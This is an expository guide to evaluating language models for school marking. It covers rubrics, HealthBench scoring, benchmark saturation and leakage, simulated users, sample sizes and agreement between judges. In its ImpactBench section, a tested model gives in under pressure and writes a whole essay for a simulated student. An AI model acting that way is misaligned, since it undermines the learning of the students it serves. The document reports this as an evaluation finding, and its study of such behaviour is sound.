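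Shrivastava and Aoyagui use these two metrics to show that a single dimension, robustness to rewording, may need to be measured in different ways. A creative writer who cares about diction and sentence structure could use BLEU, and would welcome a low score because it means more variety. A healthcare provider cares whether the advice stays the same, so it could use BERTScore and would want a high score. Comments on pupils' work are closer to the healthcare case, since their wording can differ as long as they mean the same thing. The school needs neither metric for the marks, because it can subtract one mark from the other.

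Such metrics are fast and give the same result every time, but resemblance is a poor guide to quality. "Roots absorb water" and "roots never absorb water" differ by one word but contradict each other. A good comment may also look nothing like the teacher's model comment.

Researchers have nonetheless kept using BLEU. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and BLEU and ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, were among the main ones even for open-ended tasks. Many papers used general-purpose metrics as a stand-in for quality without specifying which dimension the metrics were meant to measure. BLEU is easier to justify in translation, where there is usually a reference translation to compare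 against, and 81.5% of translation papers reported it.

### Yes/no checklists

A scorer uses a checklist to judge whether an answer has particular features, regardless of its wording. Each criterion should cover one thing, because a scorer can't give a clear verdict on "accurate and encouraging" when a comment is accurate but not encouraging. A failed criterion then shows what went wrong, which a similarity score can't do.

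Software can check some criteria better than people can. The practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* generally preferred code for counts, formats and required phrases, and some didn't trust themselves to judge criteria such as word count. Gumus had software detect made-up citations by comparing each answer with the record of what the agent had retrieved. The school could use code to check that a model wrote exactly ten questions, and ask teachers to judge whether the questions were good.

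Work on AI health advice supports the use of small yes/no criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 such criteria for AI systems that give personal health advice. A panel of experts developed the criteria while reviewing 4,000 real user queries. For each new query, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets them.

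Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an existing judge that scores answers more holistically, against general principles. They measured how closely each method's scores matched those of six experts, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 means perfect agreement. The holistic judge reached 0.291 and RubricsTree reached 0.876. On individual criteria, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.431 to 0.787.

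They also degraded the conditions under which the health system worked, for example by replacing a user's real blood-pressure readings with plausible false ones. A good judge should give the degraded answers lower scores. Across four kinds of query and four kinds of degradation, the holistic judge gave the degraded answers higher average scores in 9 of the 16 combinations. RubricsTree lowered the average in all 16. It lowered the score almost every time the data was false, but in only 63% to 76% of cases when instructions were missing.

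These results do not isolate the effect of the yes/no format, because RubricsTree also had criteria grounded in medical literature, a way of choosing among them and its own weights. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. Only one of the six experts was an experienced physician, and the researchers were testing their own system. The results are a reasonable basis for the school to break "good feedback" into smaller questions, but it shouldn't expect a threefold gain in agreement from doing so.

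The rule for combining the verdicts can make the same performance look strong or weak. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, has 1,275 criteria across 100 documents, or about 13 for each. Its main score credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in September 2026, passed 33.2% of the tasks. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time would pass only about 34% of tasks if its failures were independent (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34), so a low score is compatible with meeting most of the criteria. An all-or-nothing rule suits work in which any error makes the result unusable, but it would be harsh on a lesson plan that a teacher can easily correct.

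A checklist also misses any problem its writers didn't foresee. A comment could meet both of the school's criteria for pedagogical alignment and still include an insult. Artificial Analysis guards against one such problem in its version of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. It also checks each document against its sources for invented material, and gives no credit to work that contains a serious invention, even if the work meets every criterion.

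### Weighted rubrics and HealthBench

A plain checklist counts a forgotten greeting and a dangerous dose as equal failures. A weighted rubric gives criteria different numbers of points, including negative points for things an answer should not do. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

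HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations with patients or health workers, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, an average of almost ten per conversation. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are used wherever they are relevant. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries. About 30% of the criteria it applied described content to avoid.

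Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. They work at Synduct, a company that makes a medical assistant. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points alone:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

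Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

- explains when to seek urgent care (+7)
- asks how old the child is (+5)
- uses plain language (+3)
- recommends a dose without knowing the child's weight (−6)

An answer that meets the first, third and fourth criteria scores (7 + 3 − 6) ÷ 15, or about 27%. Without the dose it would have scored 67%. The 15 includes only the positive points, so an answer that earns all of them and avoids the penalty scores 100%.

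Ravichandran and colleagues also limit the final score to between 0 and 100%. Anyone who adopts the rule needs to decide whether to apply that limit to each answer or only to the average. If it applies to each answer, harmful advice can score the same as an empty answer, and the average does not reflect the difference.

One conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues describe shows how much the weights matter. A clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and has falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for the specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The model's answer mentioned fluids but neither the call for help nor the dose, so it scored (7 − 10) ÷ 25, or −12%, which the lower limit raises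 to zero. With the call for help at the start, it would have scored 17 ÷ 25, or 68%. Because two criteria covered that omission, it lowered the score by 80 percentage points before the limit was applied. Counting an omission twice may be right for an emergency, but it should be deliberate.

Evaluators can use weights to state their priorities openly. Gumus set a penalty of 6 points for a made-up citation so that it would outweigh the 5 points for getting the direction and size of a treatment's effect right. Zhang and colleagues arranged their criteria in a tree and divided each branch's weight equally among the branches below it, instead of setting weights by hand. With this method, a criterion's weight depends on how many others share its branch, even if nobody decided that it should matter more or less than criteria elsewhere. If a tree has two main branches, one with two criteria and the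 other with five, each criterion counts for 25% in the first and 10% in the second.

HealthBench also assigns each criterion to one of five headings (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following), so one set of verdicts can produce five separate scores as well as the total. The school could label its own criteria by dimension in the same way, and teachers would need to read each answer only once. Physicians sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, and the benchmark's automated grader matches them about as well as they match one another. This agreement is covered in the section on scoring.

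A rubric made mostly of positive criteria can also reward length, since a long answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for professional help, each with its own rubric. The cases cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to the abstract reproduced in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. At least three physicians wrote and repeatedly reviewed each rubric over three phases. OpenAI chose the cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models, so a low score doesn't mean that a model usually fails at such work.

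*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, gives an answer no credit unless it covers at least 10 of the case's 30 criteria. The researchers calibrated this threshold with physicians. It stops a model from getting credit for answers that are too incomplete to use, but a single criterion can make a large difference to the score of an answer near the threshold.

### Rating scales, comparisons and questionnaires

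Some qualities come in degrees that a yes or no can't capture. An anchored rating scale describes what each score means, preferably with an example. For pedagogical alignment, the school might use four levels:

1. The comment only says that the answer is wrong.
2. It gives the correct explanation but ignores what the pupil wrote.
3. It mentions something usable in the pupil's answer but then starts afresh.
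4. It leads from the pupil's idea to the correct explanation.

Without these descriptions, one teacher may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Gumus cites an evaluation programme in which two reviewers who scored the same batches differed in severity by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to hide a real difference between models if each reviewer scored a different one. Descriptions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Averaging the scores can also mislead, because the step from 1 to 2 may matter much less to a pupil than the step from 3 to 4.

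*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that builds scoring rules from examples. Teachers could write the levels in a similar way, by sorting real comments into groups by quality, then noting what the comments in each group share and how they differ from those in the next group. The levels also have to cover every comment. The scale above has no place for a comment that builds skilfully on the pupil's idea but reaches a false conclusion, so the school would have to decide whether accuracy, which it scores separately, should affect the level.

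In pairwise comparison, a scorer sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, so nobody has to define levels. This is often easier than giving each answer a number, and it suits qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe. Artificial Analysis uses it for short videos and interactive 3D scenes. It also combines pairwise comparison with rubrics in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that covers analysis and presentation.

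A rating system such as Elo, which comes from chess, can turn many of these choices into a ranking. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for model A over model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. The rating doesn't measure whether either model is good enough. If A and B both write discouraging comments, one of them still wins, so the school couldn't use a pairwise rating to set a minimum standard. Scorers may also choose an answer for reasons outside the dimension, such as its length or tone. *Who Validates the Validators?* notes that the order of the answers can also consistently sway model judges.

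A user questionnaire asks people about their experience with the model, such as whether a comment was discouraging. The holistic judge that did so badly against RubricsTree had been used in its developers' study with over 13,000 users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this study identified many needs that traditional evaluations had missed. Users' needs can evidently differ from what experts approve of, so a questionnaire and an expert rubric are poor substitutes for each other. Questionnaires are weak evidence of accuracy, which the scorers in the Indian health study found hard to judge. Pupils may also rate a generous marker highly. The school would learn more from "What did you change after reading this comment?" than from "Was this comment helpful?"

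### Criteria that change during grading

People rarely write good criteria on the first attempt, because they don't yet know what the models will do. *Who Validates the Validators?* named this problem "criteria drift" in 2024. The nine practitioners in the study needed criteria to grade the outputs, and they changed those criteria as they graded.

The task was to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from tweets. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them also said twice that they had failed an output only to be consistent with earlier grades. The researchers compare the participants to teachers,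 who often revise a marking scheme when they see which mistakes pupils make.

Such changes can be improvements, since an output may reveal a fault nobody had considered. They can also lower the standard to whatever the models achieve, as the change from "all" to "most" may have done. The working definition helps to tell which has happened, since a change that adds something the criterion had missed from the definition is a correction. Before changing a criterion because every model fails it, the school should ask whether teachers would accept the same fault from a colleague.

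More recent methods are meant to find the missing criteria sooner. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task and derives criteria from their differences, so nobody has to grade them first. This should be good at finding differences between the models, but it can't reveal a fault that all the attempts share. If A, B and C all ignore the pupil's own reasoning, for example, only a teacher is likely to notice.

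A school can work with changing criteria by allowing changes up to a fixed point and none after it:

1. Draft the criteria from the working definition, with an example and a counterexample for each.
2. Pilot them on real outputs that will not count towards the result, with the models' names hidden.
3. Revise the criteria that scorers misread or disagreed about, add any that were missing, and score the pilot outputs again.
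4. Freeze the wording, the points and the rule for combining them, then score the new outputs that will decide the result.

For the pilot, one participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* recommended looking at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. The pilot should also include some answers whose correct score is obvious. Gumus had the judge apply the rubrics to an empty answer, which should meet no criterion. On 14 of the first 30 items, the judge marked the criterion for refusing to answer as met, because it counted an empty answer as a refusal. After Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, the judge marked none of the 745 criteria in use as met by an empty answer.

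Another useful check is to reverse a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answers in HealthBench conversations the same and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The verdicts should have reversed too, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of openly available models. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, if a judge gives the same verdict on "names a correct idea in the pupil's answer" and on its opposite, the school knows the judge isn't applying the criterion.

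Specialists can help revise the rubric without redesigning all of it. Gumus drafted the criteria alone and has asked physicians to mark each one "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". They will resolve disagreements in writing before the wording is final, and a log will record every change. This review was still under way in November 2026, so the published scores are based on the unreviewed draft. Heads of department could review the school's criteria the same way in perhaps an hour.

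Freezing the criteria before seeing the results prevents anyone from changing them, even unintentionally, in a way that favours a preferred model. If a later model makes a kind of mistake that nobody foresaw, the school can still write a second version of the rubric and use it to score A, B and C again.

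## Assembling test material that matches the deployment setting

Once the school has fixed its criteria, it needs material to test models A, B and C on. It should first describe the marking the chosen model will do: how it divides between subjects and year groups, how long pupils' answers are, and how many pupils write in a second language. It can then collect items in roughly those proportions.

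### Where items come from

Test items can come from six kinds of source, and an evaluation can mix them. The table lists the main risks of each. Leakage means that a model has trained on the test items, so it may recall an answer instead of working it out.

| Source | Realism | Privacy problems | Leakage risk | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | High, for tasks people already give to a model | Serious, especially with children's work | High for public logs, low for private ones | Users' tasks and habits change |
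| Cases written by experts | High if the writers know the setting | Few | Low until someone publishes them | Syllabuses and rules change |
| Existing benchmarks, filtered for relevance | Often low | Few | High | Leading models approach full marks |
| Synthetic items, written by a model | Varies, so people need to check | Few, unless real work serves as a template | Low while the items stay private | They keep the habits of an ageing model |
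| Simulated users | Moderate, since they respond to the model but not quite as people would | Few | Low for new conversations, higher for published scenarios | The simulating model changes or disappears |
| Live trials | Highest | Serious, and participants must consent | Very low | The result describes one version of a model with one group of users |

The school has no logs until it adopts a model, but work its teachers have already marked is a good substitute. It contains the mistakes pupils make, and the teachers' marks provide a reference for adherence. Removing names may not protect the pupils, because an essay about a parent's illness can identify its author. A teacher could retype such an answer, keeping the mistake and changing the personal details.

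The school can avoid that trouble by using public logs, but these may not contain the right tasks. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, searched about 4.5 million conversations that users had agreed to share. They wanted at least 50 requests for each of 2,087 work activities in a US government catalogue, but found enough for only 143, or 6.9%. They estimated that a much more expensive search could reach 38.6%. Tutoring was not among the 143, even though it is one of the most frequent activities in Anthropic's figures on Claude use. Logged conversations are also awkward to reuse, because the user's second message was a reply to a different model's answer.

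To fill the gaps, Wan and colleagues generated synthetic requests. Asking a model directly for test questions had produced poor ones, so they had a model play a worker who explains where a chatbot would save time. They then used a model to check that each request was realistic and answerable. On 20 activities with both real and synthetic requests, the two sets of results had an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same ranking of models. That may be enough to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between two close candidates. Wan and colleagues also concede that GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with much more expensive items from working professionals, has better questions.

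The school's teachers could write cases missing from past work, such as an answer in which the pupil asks the model for a higher mark. A model could then draft variations. However, models that play people tend to be predictable, cooperative and well organised, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes, so invented answers may contain neater mistakes than real ones. To check, the school could mix real and invented answers and see whether a teacher can tell them apart.

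Only a live trial shows what pupils do with a comment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes field tests with human users in its ARIA programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Any bad feedback would harm pupils, so the school should hold a trial only after other tests have eliminated the weaker models.

### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

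Filtering an existing benchmark takes the least work. For the school's accuracy dimension, Shrivastava and Aoyagui suggested in 2025 using the high-school questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. These questions no longer separate leading models, which routinely score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have not provided MMLU scores for those models. Developers can omit a result for reasons other than saturation, however. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks MMLU 126th among the benchmarks it rates, mainly because of saturation.

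*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. School-level questions are particularly easy for current models. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), five openly available models scored between 96% and 98% on the high-school questions. One small model scored only 81%, so such a test can still rule out a weak candidate.

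Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a valid test means models can do the task. The school could therefore largely assume that a leading model has basic subject knowledge, and concentrate on marking and feedback. For a more demanding test of knowledge, the school could turn to *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which uses high-school examinations and scores the working as well as the final answer.

High scores can also result from leakage. Exam boards often publish past papers with their marking schemes, so the school should assume that models have trained on them. It could compare each model's results on published papers with its results on new questions of similar difficulty. If one model's score dropped much more than the others' on the new questions, that would suggest it had memorised some of the published answers.

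One defence is to keep replacing the questions, as LiveBench, a general benchmark, does every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Another is to hide them, as NIST does in a new programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis. Hiding the questions stops models from memorising the answers, but scores can still saturate as models get better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test data did little to prevent saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The school should keep its items off the web and check whether each provider trains on the text that customers submit.

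### ImpactBench, from an expert's concern to a score

Some behaviour only appears in conversation. A model may decline to write a pupil's essay when first asked and then give in at the third request. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use simulated conversations to test whether models support or undermine their users' wellbeing. Their method, published in October 2026, has six steps:

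1. An expert proposes a construct, such as whether a model does a student's thinking for them, and cites evidence that it matters. The researchers also adapt constructs from existing tests.
2. A language model drafts metrics, which are behaviours that someone could observe in a conversation, and experts revise them. A metric describes either something desirable that the model should do or something harmful that it should avoid.
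3. Another model writes three scenarios for each metric, with a teenage and an adult version of each. A scenario sets out the user's circumstances and goal, and objectives for particular turns. For example, a learner might ask the model to choose between two courses, then stress at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.
4. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user in a conversation of up to six turns with the model being tested. It adapts to the replies while pursuing the planned objectives.
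5. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Nobody tells it whether the behaviour counts as good or bad.
6. Human experts review a sample of the conversations and verdicts.

The current version has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Testing ten models on six scenarios per metric produced 48,540 conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

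They did worst on learning and skill development, with figures of 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but, when pressed, wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". Results on some metrics varied with the user's age. Models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the user was a teenager. The school should test for this before it lets pupils question a model directly.

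In the expert review, the experts' majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667). Several experts reviewed the same conversations for only four metrics, apparently nine conversations per metric, so these figures may come from just 36 cases. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the review does not validate all 809 metrics.

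Two of the ten tested models also helped to run the test. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. Luna came second on both overall measures. That isn't evidence of favouritism, but the school could avoid the suspicion by using models from outside its shortlist for both roles.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5 for their simulator from six candidates after five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated the realism of each. They also tested the planned objectives by running the same scenarios repeatedly with and without them. The rate at which pairs of runs differed on which objectives the user had covered fell from 18.9% without the plan to 6.1% with it, so planning made the test more consistent.

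The evidence for two other features was inconclusive. Telling the simulated user to try to provoke a failure raised the share of failures detected from 35.9% to 39.8%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points. Adding typing quirks made no clear difference either.

Ten experts then rated 86 conversations. They found 81.4% somewhat or very realistic and judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9%. ImpactBench is therefore a stress test, so its failure rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

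Unlike these checks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones, in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators made the agent's job easier because they tended to provide all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their findings made some behaviour more human but lowered the overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

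The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers might behave differently. Still, the study and ImpactBench show that a simulated user can be too compliant or too relentless. A compliant simulated pupil would make models A, B and C look better than they would be in a normal lesson, and a relentless one would make them look worse.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and document writing to test how well simulators could stand in for people. With a plain prompt, the simulators' ratings of the assistants had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings. Giving the simulators profiles of users' knowledge and writing style raised the correlation to 0.77. The school could write similar profiles with its teachers, including some for pupils who write in a second language.

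Even a lifelike simulated student cannot show whether real people learn. TeachBench scored models by how much its simulated students improved, but a language model playing a student may already know the material. Six turns are also too few to show whether pupils come to depend on the model over a year. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the models' ranking stays the same.

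### How many items are enough

If one model scores 77% and another 72%, the gap may be due to the choice of test items. The number of items needed depends on the smallest gap that would affect the decision and on the test's power, its chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides the general formulas. The versions below apply when each model answers each item once and either passes or fails.

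If each model gets different items, the calculation is:

items per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ gap²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' scores as fractions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much pass/fail results vary from item to item. With both scores near 75% and a gap of 5 points, the result is 7.84 × 0.375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,180 items per model. Three models would need about 3,540 in total.

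If every model gets the same items, a hard question affects them all, and the school can compare results item by item:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − gap²) ÷ gap²

Here d is the share of items on which one model passes and the other fails. On each item, the first model's result minus the second's is 1, −1 or 0. The square of that difference is 1 when the results differ and 0 otherwise, so its average is d. Subtracting the square of the average gap gives the variance. If two models differ on 20% of items, the school needs 7.84 × 0.1975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 620 items. It can use the same 620 items for all three models, but someone would still have to score 1,860 answers.

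*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that items both models pass or both fail do not show which model is better. Detecting the same gap therefore takes fewer items when the models' results rarely differ. The school can use its pilot to estimate d, the share of items on which the results differ, before deciding how many items to collect.

With only 100 shared items and the same 20% of differing results, the school could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 12 points. Filtering a benchmark by subject can leave too few items to detect smaller gaps. The MMLU high-school subjects listed in *Thinking Inertia* (2026) range from 100 questions for computer science to 545 for psychology. *MedHELM* (2025) reports the smallest detectable gap for each of its benchmarks, which ranges from under 1 point to almost 9.

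The required number refers only to items that count towards a score. In the school's illustrative honesty test, model A guessed on 20% of 50 questions and model B on 40% of 25. If these are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −2 to 42, so the models may guess equally often. If the rates stayed the same over 400 questions, the interval would run from about 9 to 31.

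Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Ten answers by one pupil may share the same misunderstanding, and a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. The school would do better to take one answer from each of many pupils than many answers from a few.

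Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Miller's full formula includes this:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ²

The two z terms are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above, and δ is the gap. The ω² term measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K is the number of times it answers each question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More repetition would help only a little, because it leaves ω² unchanged. Miller advises against making a model less random just to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

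### From these items to the ones pupils will write

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. The school needs generalized accuracy because its pupils will write new answers rather than repeat the 620 it tested. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of items would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

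Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields. The method uses all the results at once to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, its estimates were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

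The method also provides information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, according to NIST's *New Report*. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The school should therefore be cautious about relying on teachers to predict which items will be hard for a model.

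Two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, show why an average can be misleading. The models scored about 83% on both, but the scores varied for different reasons. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, and their performance varied more from question to question. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their performance differed less between questions, but they answered each one less consistently. Adding questions would most improve the first estimate, while repeating the same questions would help more with the second.

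## Scoring answers with experts and model judges

The school has to score each of its 1,860 answers on every criterion. It can use domain experts such as heads of department, lay raters such as pupils and parents, or a model judge. It will probably need a mixture, because the criteria call for different kinds of knowledge.

### Who should score what

Experts should score criteria that require specialist knowledge, such as whether a comment is correct. They also have to score the sample that the school uses to check a model judge, because agreement with unreliable scores wouldn't show that the judge is accurate.

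Lay raters can judge whether a comment is clear and do checks that require careful reading but no special training. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, people without clinical expertise checked a sample of statements in Google's health summaries against the web pages cited for them. A model judge that OpenAI had already compared with physicians scored the clinical criteria. Lay raters still need the right experience, though. Johnson and colleagues point to earlier research in which anonymous online workers often knew too little about a culture to assess images of it, even with reference photographs. Similarly, an anonymous online worker can't judge whether a comment would discourage a 14-year-old at this school.

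A model judge is useful when there are too many answers for people to read. It suits criteria that it applies about as well as experts do, which the school can identify only by testing it. Gumus used software to detect made-up citations because the judge had missed some in a pilot and had flagged real citations as made up.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two scorers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes scorers look good when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. Suppose two teachers apply one criterion to the same 200 comments. Each marks 90% of them "met", and the two agree on 85%. (These figures are illustrative.)

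| | Second teacher: met | Second teacher: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher: met | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First teacher: not met | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two people who each marked 90% of comments "met" at random would both choose "met" 81% of the time and "not met" 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the teachers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

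kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This one is so low because, as the table shows, the second teacher failed only five of the 20 comments that the first teacher failed. The teachers agree that most comments are fine, but not on which ones are bad.

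Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is rare, because it then depends on a handful of answers. Gumus therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.82 for these teachers. The large difference between these two respectable statistics is a good reason to publish the table's four counts, from which readers can calculate either.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. A verdict's F1 is twice the number of answers on which both scorers gave it, divided by the total number of times the two scorers gave it. For "met" this is 330 ÷ 360, or 0.92, and for "not met" it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, so macro-F1 is 0.58. A judge that marked every comment "met" would match the first teacher on 90% of comments, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

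Rating scales need a different statistic, since a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 1 and a 4. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the differences between answers with the differences between raters. Bedi and colleagues used this version for two raters:

ICC = (variation between answers − leftover variation) ÷ variation between answers

The leftover variation is what remains after accounting for each answer's average score and each rater's general severity. If it is as large as the variation between answers, the ICC is zero. Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so two raters could have a perfect ICC even if one always scored a point lower than the other. This doesn't matter for ranking models, but it could hide a serious problem if the school wants to set a minimum score.

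### How closely model judges match experts

For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three models from different developers: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each juror rated an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's score was the average of all nine ratings. Twenty clinicians then rated a sample of the answers, with at least two clinicians rating each one. The ICC between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury could substitute for clinicians.

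That conclusion rests on 56 items from two datasets. The jury's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69 and contains the clinicians' interval, from 0.30 to 0.59. The jury did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) and better on communication with patients (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, the text-similarity metric, reached 0.44 overall, which is also slightly above the clinicians, but few people would accept it as a replacement for them.

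The comparison also favours the jury, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. Bedi and colleagues compared the average of the jury's nine ratings with an average across clinicians, whereas the clinicians' own figure compares one person with another. The jury's figure of 0.47 is also not high in itself, since it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31 if both sets of scores have the same spread.

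HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of about 0.71 against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians' macro-F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a random 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for the grader and 0.681 for the physicians. Agreement among physicians is therefore limited, and the grader agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another.

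*ClinConsensus* reports a larger comparison, in which two separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians judged 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this produced 82,500 matched decisions. The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. The physicians agreed least on answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency help.

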